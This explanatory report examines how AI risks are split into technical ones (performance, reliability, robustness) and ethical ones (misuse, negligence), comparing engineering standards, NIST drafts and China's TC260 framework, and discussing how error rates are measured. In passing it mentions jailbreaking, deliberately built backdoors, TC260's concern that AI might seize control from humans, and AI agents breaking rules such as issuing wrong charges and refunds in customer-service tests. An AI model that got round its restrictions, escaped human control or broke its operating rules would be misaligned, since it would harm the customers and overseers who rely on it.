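# Technical and ethical risks of AI: separating performance and reliability from misuse and negligence

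## What do the words technical risk and ethical risk mean?

One common way to sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is to divide them into technical and ethical risks. Technical risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm by performing badly or unreliably when people use it as intended. Ethical risk is the chance that people cause harm by misusing the system or by being negligent when they build, deploy or use it.

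Suppose a company sells a hospital software that monitors patients' records and sounds an alarm when someone may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can be fatal. The company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurses and doctors who act on the alarm are the users. The software can miss a case, staff can ignore an alarm, the hospital can install the software without testing it, and an employee can use it to snoop on patients. The missed case looks like a technical risk and the other three events look like ethical risks, and for some purposes that distinction is enough. But "technical" and "ethical" have other meanings in engineering standards and in philosophy, and how the four events are classified depends on which meanings are used.

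### Risk, performance and reliability

Safety engineers often take their definition of risk from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote for people who draft standards. It defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For the sepsis alarm, that means the number of patients for whom the ward relies on it, the rate at which it misses cases, and the chance that a nurse notices a case it missed. Staff behaviour therefore affects the risk even when the fault is wholly in the software. An alarm that misses 20 patients in a thousand on a ward where nurses check every hour may carry less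 risk than one that misses five in a thousand on a ward where nobody else checks.

Guide 51 defines harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, which leaves out violations of privacy and unfair treatment. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) contrasts Guide 51 with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. A hospital may count confidentiality among its objectives, so this definition can cover a privacy breach that Guide 51 would leave out.

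Performance is how well a system does its task on average. Reliability is how consistently it does the task across repeated runs and over time. A system can have a good average and still be unreliable. Suppose the hospital runs the same ten patient records through two alarms, ten times each. Software built on a language model can return different answers to identical input. Alarm A gets nine of the records right every time and the tenth wrong every time. Alarm B gets each record right nine times out of ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which run will go wrong. Both are right 90 times in 100. With alarm A, the hospital can find out what is unusual about the tenth patient, perhaps a drug that suppresses fever, and have a doctor watch such patients. With alarm B, it can't identify which patients need the extra attention. If alarm B checks a patient five times in a night and its errors are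 independent, it has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of being right all five times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task they take p, the share of runs that succeed, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The score is 1 when all runs of each task end the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. Alarm B scores 0.64. Alarm A scores 1 even though it fails the tenth patient every time, and an alarm that never sounded would also score 1, so the score means little unless performance is reported with it.

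Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, including under attack. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the hospital's laboratory renames a field in its blood results and alarm A's accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, its robustness to that change is 0.7. Their tests cover faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, but not deliberate attacks.

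Many engineers use "reliability" to mean all of this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls a system reliable when it dependably performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, with evidence to back the claim. Under this definition, robustness is one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, well-founded confidence and limits on how bad a failure can get. The narrower sense is more useful for telling one defect from another, but the broad sense is common in the engineering literature.

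Real AI systems can also improve in performance without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant work and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and reliability did improve moderately in the customer-service simulation. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that models become more reliable as their average performance improves. In the researchers' view, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest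 may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Misuse and negligence

In everyday speech, and in most writing on AI security, misuse means using a system to cause harm or knowingly breaking the rules for its use, as when a hospital employee snoops on patients. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, where people trust automation more than its performance warrants and so fail to monitor it or make skewed decisions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes such misuse as inadvertent and gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Similarly, a nurse might stop checking a patient because the alarm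 is silent. She means no harm, and a safeguard against malicious users would not protect her patient. Because the two kinds of misuse need different responses, it is safer to call the snooping "deliberate misuse" and the nurse's mistake "over-reliance".

Parasuraman and Riley called ignoring an alarm disuse. They said it was commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare a condition is when they set the device's sensitivity. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alarm that is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the well sounds for 18 patients with sepsis and 98 without it. A nurse who has learned to ignore it is right that most of its alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley's remaining category, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a job without proper regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. They thought abuse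 could promote both over-reliance and disuse, so designers and managers may be partly responsible when a nurse ignores an alarm.

Guide 51 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Whether a use qualifies depends on what the supplier could have predicted, not on the user's motives. ISO/IEC require the drafters of safety standards to consider such use along with the intended use, so predictable human error becomes a problem for designers to address.

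Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken in the same position. It does not require bad intent. A hospital that switches on the sepsis alarm in every ward may sincerely hope to save lives, but it is at fault for not first trying the alarm on its own patients. Courts have their own test, based on duty, breach and resulting damage. For moral blame, *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, offers a workable standard. If a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian, its developer has to explain why, but blaming the developer also requires showing that it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and failed to use effective means of reducing the risk.

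### Competing definitions of ethical risk

BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, contains one of the earliest formal definitions of ethical risk. As quoted in *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020), the standard defines ethical harm as anything that threatens "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The definition resembles the one in Guide 51 but uses a different kind of harm. It applies whether a person or a machine caused the harm.

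Winfield and Winkle try the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks, recognises faces and lets parents watch their child remotely. Their ethical assessment includes hackers who take control of the bear's sensors, a child who believes the bear has feelings for her, and parents who come to rely on it as a child minder. It therefore covers a crime, an effect of the design and a case of over-reliance. To address the parents' over-trust, they propose changing the product by removing the child-minding function. They also include batteries that might catch fire, but list them separately under physical risks. BSI (2023), which publishes the standard, describes ethical hazards in the current edition as broader than physical ones and adds that physical hazards imply ethical hazards. If the same reasoning were applied to hospital software, a missed case of sepsis would be an ethical matter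 simply because the patient might die.

IEEE 7000, a system design standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines ethical risk in terms of values instead of harm. Douglas and colleagues quote its definition of ethical risk as a "risk to ethical values", where risk has the looser sense of ISO 31000 and ethical values are those a culture uses to judge right and wrong. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), lists transparency, sustainability, privacy, fairness and accountability as examples. It does not prescribe what is ethical, and leaves project teams, stakeholder groups and an organisation's leaders to determine the values at stake. The same defect can therefore be an ethical risk in one project and not in another. If the hospital names equal treatment of old and young patients as a value, an alarm that misses more cases in old patients becomes an ethical risk there, whatever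 the cause in the software.

In *Ethical Risk Factors and Mechanisms in Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, Guan, Dong and Zhao (2022) nearly reverse the usual division between technical and ethical risk. They coded a body of Chinese and English writing on the subject and concluded that the main sources of ethical risk were technological uncertainty, incomplete data and management errors. Most engineers would call the first two technical problems. Only management errors would count as ethical if the word meant human fault.

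Douglas and colleagues raise a different objection, that definitions based on harm can miss wrongs that harm no one. Someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody, for example, may still have done wrong. They instead define an ethical risk as a risk connected with an AI system that may lead one stakeholder to fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. Stakeholders include developers and users, as well as people who never touch the system, such as patients or pedestrians.

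On Douglas and colleagues' account, an unreliable system can be an ethical risk even if everyone uses it as intended. Suppose the software in their robotaxi example sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians. The software may directly cause a collision, as a storm may damage a house, but they assume that neither is a moral agent, so neither can have obligations. The developer can have obligations, and it decides how the taxi operates and stands to gain from it, while people on the street bear a risk that they have little power to refuse. Control over a risk that others bear brings an obligation to manage it. Poor pedestrian recognition may lead the developer to fail in that obligation, so the defect is an ethical risk for the developer, and pedestrians are "at ethical risk" from it. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it could have foreseen and done.

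On this account, nearly every serious technical risk of a deployed system is also an ethical risk. The clearest exception is a risk that one person alone decides on, benefits from and bears, which Douglas and colleagues set aside because it involves no responsibility to others. The overlap is harmless for their purpose, which was to help developers and users notice duties that legal and technical checks overlook, but it is a real difficulty for an organisation that wants to send technical risks to one department and ethical risks to another.

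### Sorting the four events

"Technical" refers to a cause inside the system, while "ethical" may refer to a human cause, a kind of harm, or a judgement that someone is to blame. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a risk but disagree about whether it is technical or ethical, because one is classifying the cause and the other the harm or the blame. The hospital's four events show how much these classifications can differ.

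| Event | Cause | Harm | Who is responsible | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm misses a case | Error in the software | Illness or death | The developer, for the error rate; possibly nobody is to blame | A better model, or a more sensitive setting |
| Staff ignore the alarm | Human disuse after many false alarms | Illness or death | Staff, hospital and developer share it | Fewer false alarms |
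| The hospital installs it untested | A management decision | A danger to health, perhaps with no injury | The hospital | A rule that requires a trial before use |
| An employee snoops on patients | Deliberate misuse | Loss of privacy | The employee, and the hospital if access was too open | Limits on access, with a log of who looked at what |

If we sort by cause, only the missed case is technical, because people caused everything else. But this sorting is less clear than it looks, because one failure can have several linked causes. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. The repair is wrong, although no single part appears to have failed on its own. The ignored alarm is similar, because the 98 false alarms led the nurse to ignore it.

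Sorting the examples by harm instead separates the snooping from the other three. The missed case, the ignored alarm and the untested installation all threaten patients' health, which safety engineering ordinarily deals with, while the snooping threatens their privacy. Strictly speaking, Guide 51 does not count a loss of privacy as harm, but Winfield and Winkle list infringements of privacy among the societal hazards in BS 8611.

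Sorting the events by blame groups them differently. The hospital is fairly clearly to blame for the untested installation, and the employee for the snooping. Blame is less clear for the missed case, which may fall within an error rate that the developer disclosed and nobody knew how to lower. Most people in the nurse's place would also have stopped listening to the alarm, though an investigator might well fault whoever chose its setting.

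ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks safer design as the first remedy, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users, because guards can fail and people might not follow instructions. Under that order, engineers would be the first to address the hospital's missed case, ignored alarm and snooping. Only the untested installation would first require a change in how managers make decisions.

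Each of these classifications draws the line between technical and ethical risk in a different place, and the choice between them affects how a hospital responds. A hospital that classifies the ignored alarm as an ethical risk, because a person ignored it, will probably send its nurses on a training course, but the alarm will still sound for 98 patients who do not have sepsis.

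## Who has divided AI risks this way, and where did they draw the line?

Several groups that write or advise on technical standards have tried to separate the technical side of AI risk from the human side. Three examples are a taxonomy from a German institute for occupational safety, a series of drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a framework from a Chinese standards committee. None of the three draws the line between unreliability on one side and misuse and negligence on the other, although the Chinese framework comes close.

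### Ethical aspects and reliability in a German taxonomy

Steimers and Schneider, who work for the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, wanted a list of risk sources for people who assess machines that contain AI. They drew candidates from research on machine learning and compared them with existing work on quality assurance and certification. Then they looked at fatal accidents and checked whether the list would have led an assessor to the defects that investigators later found. It usually would have, but some accidents had come from weak hardware, which wasn't on the list, so they added it.

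Three of the eight entries on the finished list are ethical: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability and robustness: the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. Complexity is a source of risk because nobody can specify in advance every situation the system will meet. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not grab a person. People vary so much in appearance that recognising all of them is difficult. It is easier to require that the arm grip only certain workpieces, which engineers can describe completely.

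Steimers and Schneider took their dividing line from an expert group of the European Commission, which wrote in its 2019 guidelines that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They set the law aside and sorted their entries under the other two. "Ethical" refers to values such as equal treatment or control over one's own data, and doesn't imply that anyone behaved badly. A training set with too few older patients can make a sepsis alarm unfair even if its developers took every reasonable care. The list has no category for negligence, and the assessor considers foreseeable misuse alongside intended use for every entry.

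Deliberate attacks can fall under either technical or ethical risks, depending only on what they damage. Putting stickers on a traffic sign so that an image classifier misreads it is a security problem, which belongs with reliability, while extracting personal data from a trained model is a privacy problem, which belongs with ethics, even though both attackers mean harm.

Steimers and Schneider foresaw an objection to classing fairness as an ethical risk. Adding rare cases to a training set may make a system both fairer to minorities and more robust to unfamiliar input. They kept fairness on the ethical side because an assessor asks an ethical question about it, and only the remedies overlap with the technical side. That choice is reasonable, but they could have classed several entries the other way. They classed automation as ethical, partly because it can restrict human autonomy, yet they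 warned that highly automated systems can behave unexpectedly and so endanger reliability and safety. They classed transparency with reliability, although they thought opaque systems could threaten fairness and accountability. They left safety off the list because they regard it as the result of a system being reliable and robust.

### NIST's three classes

In 2021 NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, published *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a discussion paper for a voluntary risk management framework. It divided AI risks into three classes: technical design attributes, socio-technical attributes and guiding principles. NIST put technical attributes in their own class because developers can measure them. If a largely automatic process can measure a property, the same measure may work in many fields. Engineers can then write it into a requirements document and manage the risk as they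 would in any other system.

Somebody still has to decide which measure suits the task and what score is good enough, and users have to decide what the score means for them. NIST put risks that depend on these judgements, such as safety, into the socio-technical class. When the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is safe and effective, for example, it relies on experts who judge the drug against the state of the art and society's expectations, both of which can change. NIST made fairness, accountability and transparency guiding principles because it considered such broad values too dependent on context to measure consistently across fields.

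NIST had trouble applying the classes even within that paper. It listed privacy among the broad societal values in its overview and among the socio-technical attributes a few pages later. In a comparison table, it had to split the European guidelines' single principle of "technical robustness and safety", putting robustness in the technical class and safety in the socio-technical one.

The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022) had the same three classes. NIST classed a characteristic as technical if designers and developers could control it directly and measure it by standard evaluation criteria. It listed accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience to attack. The socio-technical characteristics were explainability (how the system works), interpretability (what its output means to the user), privacy, safety, and the management of bias. NIST separated these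 because they needed significant human input and nobody could yet measure them automatically.

Neither criterion separates the properties cleanly. The developer of a sepsis alarm chooses how to train it but has little control over who attacks it or how a hospital's records change, and resilience is about such events. Yet the developer does control much of what makes the alarm biased, including the choice of training data. Measurement is also an unclear test. A computer can count the alarm's errors, but NIST itself called the threshold for acceptable accuracy "highly context-dependent". In the same draft, NIST gave error rates for determining bias as an example of a technical factor, although it had classed bias as socio-technical.

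In a comment to NIST, Mehdi Dadfarnia noted that the distinction might not be "as clear-cut" because people were already developing and automating metrics for some socio-technical issues. For example, Steimers and Schneider describe nine formal definitions of fairness, several of which a program can check from a system's results. One of them, equality of opportunity, requires that the system detect the same share of true cases in each group. The sepsis alarm would fail this test if it caught 90% of cases in young patients and 75% in old ones. By NIST's second criterion, bias would become more technical whenever someone wrote a program to calculate such figures, even though the risk to old patients had not changed.

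In August, the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) replaced the classes with a single list of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, fair with its bias managed, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable and interpretable, and "privacy-enhanced". NIST had written in March that people must use their judgement to choose metrics and thresholds for the socio-technical characteristics, and the second draft applied almost the same sentence to all seven.

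UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) welcomed the change. It commended NIST for removing a "confusing split" and for confirming that every characteristic involves human judgement. The response dates from September, after NIST had removed the split, so it is evidence of how outside experts received the decision, not of why NIST made it.

Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade had a more basic complaint, which the new list didn't resolve. In notes on NIST's August draft, McClean pointed out that the characteristics were a poor set of risk categories. A risk to someone's safety or privacy is easy to understand, but transparency, security and resilience are better thought of as controls that reduce such risks. This may be partly why they are so hard to place. A control can protect against several kinds of harm, so it can't be classified by just one.

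NIST also changed its definition of "reliable". In 2021, it called a model reliable if small changes in its input did not affect its output and it was free from measurement bias, which is close to what many people call robustness. In March 2022, reliability meant that a model consistently produced the same results. By August, NIST had adopted an international definition, much like the one from Pan and colleagues, under which a reliable item must perform as required. An alarm that gave the same wrong answer every night would meet the March definition but not the August one. Two organisations can therefore both list reliability as a technical risk but test for different things.

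Version 1.0, which NIST published in January 2023, kept the seven characteristics and did not bring back the classes. NIST drew validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as a pair that relates to all of them. This made technical performance a condition for the rest. Privacy protection can't make the sepsis alarm trustworthy if it is wrong half the time, though being right most of the time isn't enough either.

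### Inherent risks and application risks in China

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) came closest to separating faulty systems from misbehaving people. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) traces AI risks to "inherent technical flaws" and to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". It then sorts the risks into inherent risks, which arise from models, data and computing systems, and application risks, which arise when people use AI.

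The inherent risks include many familiar technical failures. Some models present false statements as fact, others perform badly when conditions change, and many reach their results in ways that nobody can trace. The application risks include obvious misuse, such as cyberattacks, terrorism, and helping people without expertise build biological weapons.

However, TC260's inherent class includes human wrongdoing, such as collecting personal data without consent and deliberately building backdoors into software, and even foreign export restrictions that interrupt the supply of chips. Its application class also includes technical failures. Under "real-world risks", TC260 lists self-driving cars and diagnostic systems that endanger people through their own mistaken decisions. The same model error can count as an inherent risk when TC260 describes the model and as an application risk when it describes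 the person who gets hurt.

Bias appears in both classes too. It is an inherent risk when it comes from poor data or the prejudices of the system's designers, and an application risk when AI is used to categorise people and treat them worse. These are different problems, since a company could discriminate on purpose with an accurate model. But TC260 proposes much the same technical remedies for both. It says developers should filter biased data out of the training set to address the inherent risk, and filter the training data and check the outputs to address discrimination in use. These steps would do little to stop a company from deliberately discriminating with an accurate model.

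"Ethical risks" are a subgroup of the application risks. They cover discrimination, disruption to employment and the social order, and the possibility that AI systems might one day seize control from humans. The last of these is very different from negligence or misuse, and many engineers would want to treat it as a failure of the technology.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee kept its two classes and added a third, derivative risks, for the broader effects of AI applications on society and the environment. The original two classes don't easily cover a case where many employers adopt AI and a whole trade loses its work, since the systems may have worked well and nobody need have abused them. Sheehan and Singer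 (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and find in the new version a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. Abuse is clearly a risk from human conduct, but loss of control may occur without anyone abusing the system.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table compares where the three schemes place five common concerns. It uses NIST's March 2022 draft, the last one with classes, and version 1.0 of TC260's scheme.

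| Concern | Steimers and Schneider | NIST, March 2022 | TC260, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Reliability and robustness | Socio-technical | Inherent |
| Privacy | Ethical | Socio-technical | Both inherent and application |
| Safety | No entry; a result of reliability and robustness | Socio-technical | No single entry; physical danger to users is under application |
| Security | Reliability and robustness | Technical | Inherent for attacks on AI; application for attacks that use AI |
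| Bias | Ethical, under fairness | Socio-technical, with fairness as a guiding principle | Both inherent and application |

Steimers and Schneider, NIST and TC260 all count most attacks on an AI system as technical, and none of them treats privacy or bias as purely technical. They disagree about how to classify explainability, though their reasons are compatible. Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off and gives no reason. Steimers and Schneider would say that the opacity makes faults harder to find, which threatens reliability. NIST would say that an explanation helps only as far as the nurse can follow it, so explainability depends on people. TC260 would trace the problem to how deep learning works, which is part of the technology.

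The schemes differ because their makers asked different questions. Steimers and Schneider asked whether a risk raises an ethical question or affects how dependably the system works. NIST asked who controls a property and whether a machine can measure it. TC260 asked whether a risk comes from the technology or from its use. Only TC260's question has much to do with human conduct, and even TC260 has no class for carelessness. It covers carelessness only in individual entries, such as the one on staff who paste confidential data into a chatbot.

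Security risks also come in two kinds. An attacker may trick an AI system into failing, or may use a working system to attack somebody else. NIST's technical class covered the first under resilience, but the March draft had no characteristic for the second. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked NIST to add a socio-technical characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse". In September, the Berkeley researchers urged NIST to have organisations identify misuse cases as part of their routine assessment. Both groups thought NIST's drafts covered misuse too briefly, a topic most people would expect to find on the human side of the line.

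A label such as "technical risk" is therefore of little use to anyone who buys or regulates AI unless they know which scheme it comes from. A hospital that asks a supplier for a technical risk assessment might receive a report that covers explainability if the supplier follows Steimers and Schneider, but not if the supplier still uses NIST's old classes, so the hospital would do better to ask about explainability by name.

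### Two research communities

Academic research is divided along a similar line, and people who study "AI ethics" tend to publish separately from those who study "AI safety". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They drew up 60 risk categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then labelled every paper twice from its title and abstract, first with the categories of the paper's own field and then with both sets together. A label from the other field's set was a sign of shared ground.

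Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some concerns appeared almost entirely in either the ethics or the safety literature. Ethics researchers wrote about people who cannot appeal against an automated decision and about data collected without consent, while safety researchers wrote about agents that explore dangerous actions while they learn and about models that fail outside their training conditions. Seven prominent categories appeared in both literatures, including poor explanations, unsuitable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

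Malicious use poses a particular problem for equating ethical risk with misuse, because safety researchers have done substantially more work on misuse and resistance to attack than ethics researchers have. Ethics researchers have only more recently taken up topics such as jailbreaking, where users get around a model's restrictions. A company that classed misuse as an ethical risk and sent it to its ethics department might be giving it to the people with less experience of it.

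The two fields often study the same event from different angles. When a system's input data start to differ from its training data, safety researchers measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers ask whether some groups lose more than others. For the sepsis alarm, both would have to examine the same change in the hospital's patients, and doing so without talking to each other would be wasteful and possibly misleading.

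Yet papers on AI ethics and AI safety rarely engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper on its engagement with the other field and its integration of that field's concerns with its own, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. They also used their own risk categories, and nobody else repeated the labelling. Still, the gap is so wide that moderate errors would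 be unlikely to close it.

The separation matters because a safeguard from one side can cause harm on the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a language model against marginalised groups, yet a team that tested only for toxic output would record an improvement. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone, so two departments could each set a reasonable target and leave the engineers unable to meet both. They recommend studying such conflicts systematically, which seems right, since an organisation can't find them by assessing each side separately.

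### Several labels instead of one line

If no single line works, a risk can carry several labels. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a long catalogue for people who write standards and codes of practice. It proposes labels for intent, whether a human or an AI triggers the risk, the stage at which the risk emerges, and whether one part fails or several parts interact badly. The nurse who ignores a sepsis alarm after too many false ones would count as an unintentional risk, triggered by both human and AI, that emerges after deployment from a bad interaction between parts. These labels give the hospital much more information than "ethical" does. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of published risks, uses a similar set of labels for causes.

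Gipiškis and colleagues also label the technical side of a risk according to whether the AI is too capable or not capable enough. Better performance would make a self-driving car that fails to recognise obstacles safer, but it would make a model that could design a new biological weapon more dangerous. They admit that even this distinction blurs, because a model that writes falsehoods might be good at fiction or bad at being truthful.

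They concluded that there is "no obvious best way" to group risk sources, provided that the grouping helps people to assess and manage them. They based this on building a catalogue and did not test rival schemes on users, so some groupings may still lead assessors to miss fewer risks than others. They also thought it more important for a list to be complete than well organised. The request from GovAI supports this view, because even if NIST had moved its existing characteristics between classes, the list would still have lacked an entry for misuse.

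## How are performance and reliability risks measured and reduced?

Engineers were estimating failure rates long before machine learning, and most of their methods carry over to AI. They define the task, test the system on a sample of cases, estimate the margin of error, repeat the same cases, change the conditions, and keep checking the system in service. Every step is harder with a system that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can predict from its code how it will handle a new case.

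### Defining the task and choosing the cases

Calling a sepsis alarm "90% accurate" means little until someone specifies which patients it is for, how early it must sound to be useful, and who decides afterwards whether a patient had sepsis. An error rate measured in adult wards can't be used to predict the error rate in a children's ward.

A narrow task makes this easier. In autumn 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a visit to a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults without severe acne and prescribes topical treatments but no pills. It works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can choose only from preapproved treatments. An evaluator can list everything such a system might prescribe, but could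 not realistically do so for a chatbot that answers any medical question.

The test cases should resemble the cases the system will handle, in kind and in proportion, but often they don't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures and benchmarks, warns that developers build and evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) under conditions that differ from those in safety-critical work. For the sepsis alarm, the best sample is a consecutive series of the hospital's own recent patients, including those with missing blood results.

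Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing models on real work. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard, even though two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

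Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They suggest that benchmark scores differ from performance on real work because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and because developers sometimes train for the test. Epoch is one employer with its own standards, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages. But a buyer who looked only at the index would not have known that its top two models fell short of what Epoch expects of its staff.

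The answer key needs checking as well. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the models' accuracy went up. The models' confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

### How much can a sample prove?

Suppose the hospital tests its alarm on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom turn out to have sepsis, and the alarm catches 18. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but an estimate from only 20 cases is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from roughly 70% to 97%. If the alarm caught 180 of 200 cases, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%, but at the same rate of illness the hospital would need to test 10,000 patients to find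 200 cases. A supplier that advertises a test on thousands of patients may therefore have measured the detection rate on only a few dozen sepsis cases.

A system that passes every trial can still have a failure rate above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to bound that rate. After n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

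The rule can be applied to the stages of Utah's acne pilot. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes on its own and doctors review its decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. If they found no errors and each patient counted as one trial, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after the first 100 patients and about 0.6% after the first 500. These bounds are calculated from the stage sizes, not reported by the pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, and if those are in addition to the first 100, the bound after both stages would be 0.5%.

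If every disagreement with a clinician counts as an error, the system is unlikely to complete 100 prescriptions without one. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, the chance of no disagreements in 100 prescriptions is 0.96^100, or less than 2%. Four disagreements in the first 100 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 9%.

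Two dermatologists may prefer different creams without either being wrong. An older Utah pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. In early data from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but doctors' agreement with an AI can't rise much above the rate at which they agree among themselves, and measuring agreement doesn't catch mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make.

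In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Passing the first stage is weaker evidence than the 98% threshold suggests, because a system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing. The second stage is a better test because it covers four times as many decisions.

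Testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Aviation engineers can rely on detailed models of how each part fails, but nobody has an equally good account of how a large neural network fails.

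An error count also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a deleted database. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure severity separately. They multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, counting a minor one as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, and subtract the result from 1. They leave this safety score out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But the safety score can itself hide serious violations, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of serious violations as well as the score.

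In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Serious violations were rare, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

Evaluators need to run each case several times to tell consistent errors from random ones, even when they have switched off a language model's deliberate randomness. Rabanser and colleagues switched it off wherever the model allowed, but the outcomes still varied. They attribute the variation to causes such as rounding in parallel calculations and changing loads on the provider's servers.

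Repeating the same tasks doesn't add new cases, though. Five runs of 26 tasks produce 130 results, but how well those results predict performance on a new task still depends mainly on the original 26 tasks.

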